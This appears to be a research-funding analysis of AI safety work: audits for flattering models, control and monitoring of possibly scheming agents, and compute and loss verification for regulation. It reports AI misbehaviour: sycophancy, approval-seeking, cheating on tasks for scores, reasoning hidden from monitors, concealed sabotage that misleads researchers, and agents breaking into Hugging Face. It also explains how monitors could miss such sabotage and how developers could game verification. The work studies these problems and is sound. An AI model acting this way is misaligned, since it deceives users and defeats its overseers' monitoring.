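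The August study suggests that developers get most of the benefit early. On deception, Chen and colleagues compared four methods from different parts of the ranking. The original model had a Petri score of 7.5, where lower is safer. A method from the middle of the ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method did no better, at 5.7. Four methods are too few to show exactly where the gains stop, but a developer who pushes a test score as high as possible may gain little from the extra effort. The developer would also need an audit that played no part in training, with scenarios it had never seen. Petri can't provide this because its scenarios are public, but outsiders who keep their own scenarios private could.

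### A model that flatters its users

Suppose an outside auditor finds that a popular model flatters its users by praising weak business plans and agreeing with false beliefs. The company retrains the model, customers trust it more, and sales rise. This looks like the situation the dilemma describes, in which a company adopts safety research because it makes money.

Whether the auditor's work was redundant depends on how soon the company would have noticed the fault. If business customers were already complaining, *p* might be 0.9 and the auditor only two months ahead. With *V* = 1 and *H* = 36 as before, the work would be worth 5.4. But many people enjoy flattery. Anthropic research published in 2023 found that assistants often give inaccurate answers that appeal to users, and that training on human feedback contributes to this. The company's satisfaction figures might look excellent despite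 the fault, and fixing it could reduce sales at first. If *p* were 0.4 and the auditor a year ahead, the value would rise to 26.4.

The spillover is small in either case. The repair adds no new capabilities, so it can only speed up progress by raising revenue. Suppose higher sales raise the company's development budget by 1% for the two months before it would have fixed the fault anyway, and progress speeds up in proportion. The company is then about 0.6 days ahead. If the fix would otherwise have taken a year, the gain is still under four days, and the industry gains less than that because some of the extra customers come from rivals.

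Stopping the flattery might not address its cause, however. The model in the 2025 auditing game had dozens of odd habits because it was trying to earn high scores, and removing one habit would have left that goal in place. Such tendencies can also arise without being planted. According to Apollo Research, its work with OpenAI showed that as reinforcement learning progresses, models can increasingly favour what a grader prefers over what the user asked for. A model with this tendency might stop flattering customers as soon as graders penalised flattery, and it would have the same reason to behave well in an audit. An auditor who reports only the flattery helps to improve a product, but one who can show that the model flatters people because it is seeking approval has found a problem that more training against the same audit may not solve.

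A finding of that second kind could lead the company to delay a release. The delay would lose it sales, so it would have had little commercial reason to pay for the discovery. The delay would also slow capabilities in the short term. OpenAI is sometimes willing to accept such a delay. It paused internal access to its long-task model after the failures it described in July 2026, and restored limited access after adding safeguards. Zvi Mowshowitz's blog quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, telling a journalist in August that the company was slowing training because unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment".

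But OpenAI was responding to what it had seen in its own models, and a company may be less willing to pause for an outsider's finding. The Belfer Center study found a documented response to only 14% of serious outside findings. The length of the pause would also overstate the slowdown if the company would soon have found the problem itself, or if a rival released an equally capable model in the meantime.

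## Control and monitoring of AI systems that may be misaligned

Even a good audit leaves some chance that a model has aims its developers would object to. Control researchers try to limit the harm such a model could do, mainly by restricting its access and watching its work. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled* compares this with security inside a company. No firm can be sure that all its employees are loyal, so a careful one sets up its systems to limit the damage a disloyal employee could do.

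Redwood is concerned about scheming models, which hide their aims and work against their developers. With control in place, such a model can cause a catastrophe only if alignment and the safeguards both fail. For example, if there is a 10% chance that a model is scheming and a 20% chance that a scheming model would defeat the safeguards, the overall risk is 2%.

Redwood Research considers control easier to test than alignment because the test concerns a model's abilities rather than its goals. Skilled people can play the part of a hostile model and see whether the safeguards stop them. Redwood's *AI Control* argues that limiting possible damage becomes more important as models get better at recognising tests, since their trustworthiness becomes harder to establish. But Redwood doesn't expect control to work on arbitrarily powerful models. It also distrusts very good test results. If a test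 put the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, Redwood would guess the true figure was 5 to 20%, because the testers might have missed something.

### A forecast and an objection to it

Delaney and colleagues found no company papers on control up to July 2024 and saw little incentive for companies to start working on it. They thought control would improve a company's reputation mainly among experts and could bring awkward publicity, since it presupposes that the company's models may have intentions the company doesn't want. They also knew of no existing or planned regulation specifically about control. They still left it off their list of areas likely to stay neglected, because nothing in it conflicted with companies' incentives and outside researchers might persuade companies that it was promising.

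In a comment on Stein-Perlman's *IAPS* (2024), a forum post about the study, a reader called sanyer asked why, if companies had few incentives to work on control and had published nothing on it, it was not listed among the areas that might progress slowly without outside effort. The objection is a good one, because predicting that companies will act once outsiders have persuaded them implies that progress will be slow if no outsider tries. A funder who read only the list of neglected areas would have undervalued control when outside work could make the most difference.

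The companies may have done more than the count of zero suggests. Another commenter found that the search had missed about half of Google DeepMind's interpretability research, so it could have missed other work too. Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper explicitly framed as control, which came from Redwood, but they pointed out that some earlier research was technically similar, such as work on using models to help people evaluate other models. So companies may have had some of the necessary techniques before they took much interest in control. *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, a forum post responding to Redwood's early work, called control "tractable and neglected" and tentatively suggested that about half its readers should work on control and half on alignment.

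### What changed when companies ran their own agents

By 2026 AI companies were using many agents to write code and do tasks on their own systems, so a badly behaved agent could hurt its developer before anyone else. In June Google DeepMind published a plan for controlling its internal agents. *Securing the future of AI agents* (Shah and Flynn, 2026) explains that the plan treats an untrusted agent as a potential insider threat, like a rogue employee. The company was evidently willing to risk the awkward publicity that Delaney and colleagues had thought might deter companies.

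Kahn (2026), in *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI*, quotes John Flynn, the company's head of security, as saying of the plan that "a significant amount of it is in place and underway". A prototype monitor had reviewed about a million coding tasks. Most of the events it flagged came from agents misunderstanding an instruction or being too eager to finish a job, not from hostile intent.

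Outside researchers probably influenced Google DeepMind's plan. Its acknowledgements include Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote Redwood's original paper on control. Google DeepMind would presumably have monitored its agents anyway, since accidental deletions are expensive. It is less obvious that the company would have planned so early for agents that try to sabotage safety research, which the plan lists as a threat. Outside researchers therefore probably contributed more to that part of the work than to monitoring in general.

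OpenAI built a monitor for its internal coding agents. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of sessions in five months. No session outside deliberate tests triggered the most serious level of alert, which is meant for behaviour such as scheming. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate alerts, many of them during those tests. These figures predate the Hugging Face incident.

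*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the signatories of the September 2026 White House accord agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to ensure that models don't break into systems in unintended ways. Although the agreement is voluntary, it makes it harder to argue that these companies would do no monitoring if charities stopped funding research on it.

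Businesses that use AI agents can now buy monitoring as well. Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) introduced Watcher, a tool that looks for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception and dangerous code. Apollo presented it as a way to avoid trading productivity against safety. According to Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, a later version that works while the agent is running catches 93% of serious failures, raises false alarms on fewer than 1% of harmless actions and adds 3 to 5% to the cost of running the agent. Apollo offers a free version and a paid one for large organisations.

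The advertised benefits are mostly ordinary commercial ones, such as preventing data leaks, deleted code and outages. Apollo Research's *Watcher is now self-serve* also promises few interruptions, on the grounds that people bypass security that slows them down. False alarms matter a lot to such customers. If an agent takes 1,000 harmless actions a day and the monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of them, the developer is needlessly interrupted five times a day.

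A charity that paid for another general monitor for coding agents would therefore compete with a commercial product and with the systems leading companies have built for themselves. Under the formula for the value of outside research, if *V* is 1, *H* is 36 months, *p* is 0.9 and the charity's tool arrives two months early, the tool is worth 5.4. In 2024, when a funder might reasonably have put *p* at 0.4 and the lead at 18 months, the same project would have been worth 28.8.

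### What control gives developers

Control adds little to a model's own abilities. Monitoring a model doesn't make it better at mathematics, and restricting its access usually makes it less useful. If researchers tested the model before and after adding a monitor, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommend, they would find almost no gain in its capabilities.

Developers can use monitoring records to improve their models. For example, if the records show that an agent keeps misreading a certain type of instruction, the company can train the next model to read it properly. Watcher can also report a problem to the agent, which may then correct its own work. Both uses mainly improve reliability, and a company with its own monitor would find the same faults without outside help.

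The effect on staff time could be larger. Apollo intends Watcher to let one engineer supervise several agents at once. If an engineer can safely follow two agents without a monitor and four with one, the company gets up to twice as much work from its agents without improving any model. At an AI company, some of that work will be research on more capable AI. The gain is smaller if the company is short of computing power, because it may not be able to run more agents.

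### Permission to deploy

With a safeguard in place, a company may also use a model it would otherwise have held back. Delaney and colleagues listed this as the only way control makes models more useful, and critics of safety research could call it the main spillover.

Let *u* be the chance that the company would have used the model without the safeguard, and let *s* be the share of the expected harm that remains when the safeguard is in place. Suppose the company will certainly use the model once it has the safeguard. The safeguard then reduces expected harm from the model only if

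*s* < *u*

Suppose unguarded use of a model would cause 100 units of harm, and a safeguard that removes 90% of it (*s* = 0.1) would lead the company to use the model. Expected harm with the safeguard is then 10. If the company had a 50% chance of using the model anyway, the safeguard reduces expected harm from 50 to 10. If that chance was only 5%, the safeguard doubles expected harm from 5 to 10, and could be worth having only if the benefits of using the model outweigh the added harm.

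Redwood's distrust of good test results matters here because a company could overestimate its safeguards. Suppose a scheming model would almost certainly cause a catastrophe if unrestrained, and a company's tests suggest that its safeguards reduce the chance to 1%. The company might think that the safeguards lower the risk as long as *u*, the chance that it would have deployed the model without them, is above 1%. If the true figure with safeguards is somewhere between 5 and 20%, a company that had been almost determined to wait would unknowingly raise the risk by deploying.

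The available evidence suggests that *u* is high for ordinary coding agents. Google DeepMind had a million agent tasks to review while its monitor was still a prototype and its plan was labelled "v0.1". It started using agents before its safeguards were complete, so better safeguards for those agents mostly reduce risk.

For the strongest models, *u* can be lower. The safeguards OpenAI added to its long-task model helped bring it back into use after the company paused access. Estimating how much the safeguards sped up AI development would require knowing how long OpenAI would otherwise have waited and what its staff did with the model once it was back in use.

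Redwood regards this kind of permission as much of the point of control. It wants companies to be able to use models that are dangerous but capable enough to reduce the risk from later models, for example by doing safety research. If such a model were kept switched off, that research would not get done. Shah and Flynn aim more broadly to "confidently deploy capable AI today". The same safeguard can serve both aims, and it doesn't limit the model to safety research.

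Suppose a safeguard lets a company use a powerful model three months earlier than it otherwise would, and the model doubles the speed of all the company's research. In those three months, the company completes six months' worth of both safety and capabilities research, so its safety research keeps pace with its models. Universities and regulators without access to the model do only three months' work, so they have less time to prepare for whatever the company builds next. They might have benefited from the model's early use if the company had used it mainly for safety research and shared the results.

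The permission is therefore a drawback when a company would otherwise have waited and uses the model mostly to build more capable ones, but it serves its purpose when the model does safety work that people couldn't have done in time. Outside researchers can't control which happens once they have published a safeguard, although a group that develops one with a company could ask how the company plans to use the model.

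### Mistakes and deliberate subversion

Companies already pay for monitors that catch ordinary mistakes, but the market seems much worse at rewarding protection against models that deliberately subvert their safeguards. A customer whose monitor misses a deleted database finds out quickly and can buy a different one, but may never know if the monitor misses well-hidden sabotage. In that case, the monitor looks as good as one that had nothing to find. This is one argument for outsiders to fund only protection against deliberate subversion.

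In OpenAI's early figures, its monitor flagged everything that employees had reported separately, which shows that it caught behaviour people could notice. It raised no top-level alerts, which is harder to interpret. If the monitor had an independent 1% chance of catching each carefully concealed sabotage attempt, 69 attempts would have about an even chance of producing no alert. There is no evidence that any such attempts took place, but the lack of alerts can't rule them out unless somebody has measured how well the monitor detects concealed behaviour.

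Google DeepMind's Rohin Shah told Kahn that a model could sabotage research by leading its users to wrong conclusions. The company's plan ranks this kind of harm among the hardest to detect. No customer would complain about it, because the users would believe the results.

Outsiders have done some of the testing this requires, mostly in short projects. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* lists a pilot in which a Redwood employee and a METR employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. Apollo Research tested a monitor for Anthropic's coding agents in a pilot described in July 2026. In September it tested one of OpenAI's monitors and found vulnerabilities, which OpenAI is working with Apollo to fix. In October Apollo announced that it was moving away from such outside testing to focus on embedded evaluations, which it expects to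 give a fuller picture of monitoring systems. That may be a better use of its staff, but it leaves fewer people testing monitors from outside.

Companies do give some attention to deliberate subversion, however. Google DeepMind's plan covers it, and OpenAI reserved its most serious alerts for it. Both have good reason to care, since they would be among the first victims. But they have less reason to commission a demanding test of a monitor by people who didn't build it and can publish the result.

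There is also too little research on misbehaviour that is deliberate but not part of a plan against the developer. Redwood Research reports that models including GPT-5.6 Sol appear to cheat on tasks because cheating raises their scores, and that some recent models also care about the scores of other agents. A funder who supported only work on scheming could overlook this behaviour, and a company that expected only honest mistakes might not look for it.

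Companies may also do too little to catch ordinary mistakes that mostly harm other people, even when their models are not misaligned. Suppose it costs $5 to have an engineer check an agent's action, and a mistake would cost the company $50,000. Checking saves the company money on average if the chance of a mistake is above 1 in 10,000. If the mistake would cost society as a whole $5 million, the engineer should check any action with a chance above 1 in a million. The company has no financial reason to check actions between these two probabilities. Outside researchers could study how often such actions go wrong, but they would need access to the company's monitoring records.

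## Research that supports verification and regulation

Verification research is for regulators, treaty partners, rival companies and others who have to check an AI developer without trusting it. A company's own staff can use its monitoring records to see what its AI agents did, but a foreign government reading the same records would first have to ask whether the company had left anything out. Verification methods therefore have to work even when the developer is trying to deceive whoever is checking.

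*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes a "Verifier" who wants to know whether a "Prover", who trains AI models, has followed agreed rules. The Prover may gain by breaking a rule but will do so only if it can still appear to comply, so a high chance of detection is enough to deter it. Shavit compares this to nuclear inspection, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or, if they run for longer in a different arrangement, for bombs. Similarly, a data centre training a harmless model looks much like one training a model for criminals, because both use the same chips.

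### From counting chips to inspecting them

A verifier first needs to know how many chips a developer has. Shavit proposes that the countries that produce specialised AI chips track each one, so that nobody can stockpile them secretly. Suppose a register lists 100,000 chips for one company, but inspectors can find only 98,500. If each chip does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, roughly what an Nvidia H100 achieves in training, the 1,500 missing chips could do about 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 100 days. A training run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in that time would need about 29,000 chips.

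The register has to cover more than the best-known companies. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half.

Inspectors could confirm roughly where a registered chip is without visiting it. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals can't travel faster than about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that answers within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Delaying the answer can only make the chip seem farther away, but the check fails if somebody copies the key to a device close to the server. The check also doesn't show what the chip is computing.

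To find that out, Shavit proposes changing the chip's firmware, the built-in software that runs it. The firmware would occasionally save a snapshot of the part of the model in the chip's memory. A model's parameters change throughout training, so the snapshot works as a fingerprint of the run. The developer could keep the snapshot private and give the verifier only a hash, a short code that would change if anything in the snapshot did.

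The developer would also have to keep a transcript of each training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model from different stages. The two sides would then use a secure procedure to check that following the transcript produces the snapshot on the chip. One way is to repeat randomly chosen parts of the run. Repeating 1% of a run of 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take about 625,000 chip-hours, or $1.25 million at $2 an hour. The results won't match exactly, because chips that add the same numbers in a different order round them differently. The verifier has to allow for this, and a dishonest developer might hide a small change within the allowance. Cryptographic proofs could in principle replace the repetition, but Shavit judged them too inefficient for the largest models.

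These records can't be trusted if the developer can secretly replace the firmware. Secure hardware guards against this through attestation. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip, and when the chip starts, it signs a hash of the firmware it has loaded. The verifier checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the approved version. A valid signature shows which software the chip loaded, but not that the software is free of flaws. Shavit wants the system to withstand government hackers, who could forge signatures if they extracted the key.

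Finally, inspectors examine a random sample of chips. If a share *f* of a developer's chips took part in a forbidden run and inspectors examine *n* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about

1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>

Suppose the developer has 100,000 chips and used 29,000 of them for a forbidden run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Inspecting 10 chips gives a 97% chance of catching it, assuming every chip involved still holds a usable snapshot. A run of 10<sup>25</sup> operations in the same time needs only 2,900 chips, and inspectors would have to examine about 100 for a 95% chance. Sampling therefore requires few inspections even for much smaller runs. Sampling can't find chips that are missing from the register, so an accurate count matters more than a large inspection team.

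Shavit argues that a verifier could use these methods to enforce rules about the total computing power used in training, the type of data, the share of training done by reinforcement learning, or the finished model's performance on agreed tests. A rule could also combine these criteria, for example by limiting test performance only for models that had a lot of reinforcement learning on writing code.

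Shavit presents this as a design with several unsolved problems. It doesn't cover small training runs, and it can't stop people from copying a dangerous model once it has been trained. Many existing chips lack the necessary security features. Shavit expected these chips to matter less as newer ones improved, but that depends on how much the old ones can still do. Epoch AI puts the world's AI computing power at the equivalent of about 20 million H100s. If the total doubled every year and every new chip had the security features, today's chips would make up only an eighth of the total after three years. Unless they had worn out, they could still complete nearly 700 simultaneous training runs of 10<sup>26</sup> operations each in 100 days.

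### A training run just under the threshold

The usual estimate of the number of operations in a training run is

*C* ≈ 6*ND*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training text. For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition), and working out how each parameter should change takes about four more. In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, *N* is the number used per token.

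A model with 5 × 10<sup>11</sup> parameters that trains on 3 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens therefore needs

6 × (5 × 10<sup>11</sup>) × (3 × 10<sup>13</sup>) = 9 × 10<sup>25</sup>

operations. This is 10% below 10<sup>26</sup>, the threshold at which California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act begin to treat a model as a frontier model with extra safety duties. If reinforcement learning afterwards adds another 15%, the total rises to just over 10<sup>26</sup>. A verifier therefore needs to know exactly which operations count, including whether to add those that another model used to write training data.

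The example is close to what leading companies do. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on December 4 that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that these included models that advanced the frontier, and that outsiders had long overestimated the computing power used to train them. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 机器之心, adds that Kaplan predicts a company might stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations in a single run, even if it did not limit the speed of its own research.

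This greatly weakens any rule that depends only on the size of one training run. A law that covers a whole company once any of its models crosses the threshold would still apply to a company that had trained one model above it, but would miss a company whose models all stayed below. The disclosure also shows that outside estimates can be unreliable. Epoch AI identified Grok-3, released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10<sup>26</sup>, and projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027. If outsiders have overestimated other companies' training runs as they did Anthropic's, the true number could be much lower.

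Anthropic has argued since June 2026 for a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations, according to 机器之心. How long this would help depends on how fast training methods improve. Epoch AI finds that the computing power needed for a given capability falls severalfold each year, possibly tenfold or more. If it falls threefold a year, a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations now will take 10<sup>25</sup> in about two years, and the new threshold will then be as out of date as the old one is today. At a tenfold rate, this will take one year.

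The same trend affects international agreements, which would rely on countries being unable to train dangerous models with the few chips they could hide. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for most such agreements. The post's example is Plan A, which would make improvements in training methods public on the assumption that inspectors could monitor every cluster of chips large enough to use them. One commenter noted that the disclosure covers only "most" Claude models, so the strongest may have used more. The commenter guessed that Claude Fable 5 took 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations, so a model equal to it would still need 10<sup>26</sup> after a threefold improvement in methods. Another commenter thought the main lesson was that secret projects are easier than assumed in Plan A, so a pause can't last as long.

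The 1,500 missing chips would need more than five years to complete 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, somebody who waited two years could train an equivalent model on the same chips in about seven months. An agreement that relies on counting chips can therefore delay the training of such a model, but the delay is shorter when training methods improve quickly or when countries share the improvements.

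Kaplan still regards computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because companies need a lot of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. This suggests that verifiers should pay more attention to the total a company uses in a year. A company that trained ten models with 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations each would stay below the threshold every time but use 9 × 10<sup>26</sup> altogether. Chip registers and firmware records could support a rule on the total, but the rule would need a way to separate research from serving customers, since both use the same chips.

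### The dispute over perplexity

Rules could instead depend on a model's ability. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22, argues for using perplexity to compare companies' models and inform shared safety standards. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, and before reinforcement learning. If the model gives the *i*th token of a text a probability *p<sub>i</sub>*, its average loss over *n* tokens is

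*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p<sub>i</sub>*

and its perplexity is *e<sup>L</sup>*. For example, if a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, its loss is about 0.92 and its perplexity about 2.5. On average, it is as uncertain as if it were choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens. Lower values are better.

OpenAI released loss figures for its models since GPT-3.5, measured on code from its own software that it had kept out of training. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI also said that a model with a loss of about 0.76 had begun to produce groundbreaking mathematics, and that it expected "further transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70. GPT-6.2 Astra has a loss of 0.761 and an unreleased model from November has a loss of 0.732, according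 to 机器之心.

Under the proposal, as Kaplan summarises it, each company would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a particular milestone. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that eight days after Pachocki's post, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman publicly called on AI companies to agree on such limits, with safeguards in place before each step.

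Unlike a compute threshold, a limit on loss still applies when a company finds a more efficient way to train. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a METR employee who was unsure that perplexity was the right measure but thought it "directionally much better than just compute". According to 机器之心, Pachocki also argues that ordinary tests stop being informative once models get nearly everything right, and that companies can measure loss before they begin reinforcement learning, which may carry its own risks.

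The time between one limit and the next could be short. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) find that the loss of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A fall from 0.732 to 0.70 would take about two and a half months at the newer rate, compared with nearly a year and a half at the older rate. However, the newer rate is based on less than a year of data. Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI's admission that it tested on a small amount of text.

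Kaplan welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but gave three reasons against using loss as the basis for a limit. The first is that loss misses the effects of reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared it with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of finished models into one score:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
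| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. Faisal reports Kaplan's conclusion that loss indicates the least a model is likely to be able to do, not the most. This is a convincing objection to a limit based on loss alone, particularly since the loss figures for OpenAI's models come from OpenAI itself. It also fits Bengio and colleagues' earlier finding that a growing share of AI improvement comes after initial training, partly from letting models use more computing power while they answer. But the objection doesn't defeat Pachocki's whole proposal, which based limits on other measurements as well as loss.

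Kaplan's second objection is that companies could easily inflate a model's loss. Developers normally make smaller and smaller adjustments to the model at the end of pretraining, which lowers its loss. A company could change this last phase and recover the lost performance later through reinforcement learning. It could also test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. Customers never see the loss, so a bad figure doesn't hurt sales. To get a bad score on a test of finished models, the company would have to sell a worse product or cheat in a way that auditors could discover more easily.

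The third objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards smaller models with heavier reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement learning exercises, and a flaw in one can teach a model to pursue high scores by bad means. As evidence, Kaplan gave misalignment scores, where lower is better, for four models that went through later training together. The scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

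Four models from one company are weak evidence for a general rule, and Kaplan calls the result preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise a test, which may have made its score look better than it should. Stronger pretraining is also a risk because models can then do more reasoning that they don't write down and a monitor therefore cannot read. OpenAI found that its models could complete more tasks without written reasoning as their loss fell. Kaplan accepts this but expects the models that act as monitors to improve as well.

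Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add a capability score for the finished model, tests of whether that model can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. Both companies therefore think loss is worth tracking, but they disagree about how much a limit should depend on it.

### What it would take to check the figures

Neither company's loss figures count as verification, because each company chose its own text and did its own testing. Faisal reports Kaplan's warning that people can compare the shapes of the two curves but not the numbers themselves. A limit that applied to both companies would need a common test.

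Models divide text into tokens differently, which makes their average losses per token hard to compare. Suppose model A divides a 1,000-character passage into 250 tokens and has an average loss of 0.80 per token, for a total of 200. Model B divides it into 200 tokens and has an average loss of 0.95, for a total of 190. Model A has the lower loss per token, but model B predicted the passage better. A shared test could solve this by dividing the total loss by the number of characters, which gives 0.20 for A and 0.19 for B.

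A developer that wants a bad result is harder to deal with. Examiners usually worry that a company has seen the questions, but here a company near the limit would benefit if its model did poorly. The verifier would therefore have to do the equivalent of elicitation, for instance by briefly training the model on the format of the test text before measuring its loss. That requires access to the pretrained model itself, which companies normally keep secret.

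Access also matters because the strongest models may not be publicly available. Anthropic's figures include an unreleased model from November that it uses internally. According to 机器之心, this model has a loss of 0.225 and a capability score of 186.3, compared with 0.237 and 179.4 for Fable 5.2, the company's best public model. A regulator who tested only public products would have underestimated Anthropic's capability score by almost seven points. Kaplan suggests that embedded evaluators test such internal models. They could also measure loss and, if their agreements allow it, report it to a regulator.

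### Who would pay

A developer gains little from making itself easier to check, but it can gain a lot from being able to check its rivals. Suppose two companies would each gain 10 if both slowed down, and a company that slowed down while its rival secretly raced ahead would lose 40. If *q* is the chance that the rival cheats without being caught, the expected gain from slowing down is

10(1 − *q*) − 40*q* = 10 − 50*q*

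Slowing down has an expected loss of 10 at *q* = 0.4, but an expected gain of 5 if better verification reduces *q* to 0.1. A company that would like to slow down but fears its rivals therefore has a reason to fund verification research.

Leading companies say they are now in roughly this position. On November 30, the day Altman and Brockman called for common limits, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. But verification methods are close to a public good, so companies will probably spend too little on them.

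Companies will more readily pay for research that shapes the rules. Pachocki acknowledged that OpenAI's loss figures would give competitors a clearer picture of its position, but published them because shared safety measures were urgent. Anthropic's reply, twelve days later, gave regulators far better information about training compute than they had before. Both companies decided what to reveal, and companies naturally favour measures that suit how they already work. Outside funding is more useful for testing the companies' proposals against each other, as METR did with OpenAI's figures, than for inventing another measure.

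Chip manufacturers have a different motive for funding this research, which is to recover sales lost to export restrictions. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, partly because of concern that the chips might help to develop weapons. Shavit suggests that such restrictions could be relaxed if the two governments agreed on permitted uses and the United States had a way to check them. Suppose the restrictions cost a manufacturer $5 billion a year in profit, and a $50 million research programme raises the chance of lifting them by two percentage points. The expected gain is $100 million a year, so the programme would pay for itself in six months. This motive makes manufacturers more likely to fund location checks without charitable help, but it doesn't give them a reason to fund methods that would lead governments to limit how many chips a company may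 own.

The cost of the research also affects who can do it. At the same prices as before, a university could train a small model with 10<sup>21</sup> operations for about $1,400, then repeatedly try to cheat its own verification method. Charities and public research agencies can easily afford this. A test on a leading model needs a developer's cooperation and perhaps a million dollars of computing, and a chip that resists tampering by a foreign government needs a manufacturer. Governments are the natural buyers of both, since they would enforce the rules, but they may not want to pay until they have decided to regulate.

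In the formula for the value of outside research, *p* therefore varies widely within this category. It might be 0.9 for measuring capability, where OpenAI and Anthropic are already competing to set the standard, but only 0.2 for ways to catch a developer that falsifies its training transcript, as in the second invented project. If both kinds of research had a 12-month lead and were used from the start, the first would be worth 14.4 and the second 31.2. Use from the start is a large assumption for the second, because it may need a law or treaty that nobody has yet written. Waiting for the treaty also has a drawback, because every year adds more chips without the necessary security features.

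### What developers would gain

Much of this research does not help developers make models more capable. A method for detecting false transcripts doesn't improve training, and storing snapshots slows it slightly. Spillovers are most likely from work on secure computing, chip management and measuring capability.

Better secure hardware could win AI companies new customers, because attestation lets a bank or hospital check which software is handling its data. Secure hardware also makes models harder to steal. But cloud providers already sell secure computing for these reasons. Verification research would mainly add protection strong enough to withstand governments, which few ordinary customers would pay for.

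Detailed records of chip activity could also help a company find idle chips. If this raised the share of its computing power in productive use from 40% to 42%, the company would have 5% more usable computing power. For a company whose usable computing power doubles every year, that is a one-time gain equal to about 26 days of growth. The real effect is probably much smaller, because chips are so expensive that companies already watch closely for idle ones.

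Published measurements may reveal more to competitors. Rivals learned from OpenAI's figures that pretraining had begun to improve quickly again, and roughly what level of loss had led to new mathematics. Anthropic probably learned little from this, since its own loss had fallen from 0.279 in early 2025 to 0.250 by April 2026. A company further behind might decide to spend more on pretraining. Verifiers can avoid most of this spillover by receiving the figures confidentially, although the public then has to trust them.

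Verification can also slow development by making it safe for companies to wait for each other. If verification led two leading companies to accept a six-week pause that neither would otherwise have risked, the delay would be longer than the 26-day gain from better chip management.

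## Whether the categories keep their place as they mature

Reinforcement learning from human feedback began as safety research, and about six years later companies needed this kind of training to release a good model. A field can therefore be undersupplied and have little spillover into capabilities, then lose both properties within a few years. Because research takes time, funders using the formula for the value of outside research should estimate *p*, the chance that companies would do the work anyway, for when the researchers will finish, not when they sign the grant.

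The hypothetical method for checking companies' claims was worth 31.2, with *p* at 0.2 and a lead of 12 months. If companies take up the subject while the researchers are still at work, *p* might rise to 0.9 and the lead might shrink to 2 months, which would reduce the value to 5.4. A funder who thinks this has a 40% chance of happening should value the project at 0.6 × 31.2 + 0.4 × 5.4, or about 20.9, which is a third less than its value under present conditions.

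### Four ways a field can change sides

An incident can create demand very quickly. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) appeared two months after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, and opens with the break-in as an example. Goodfire, which studies the insides of models, found an internal signal that accompanies reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) and built probes to detect it in real time. Such demand tends to focus on problems like the incident that caused it. The break-in gave companies an urgent reason to look for cheating agents, but much less reason to look for a model that slowly misleads the people who consult it.

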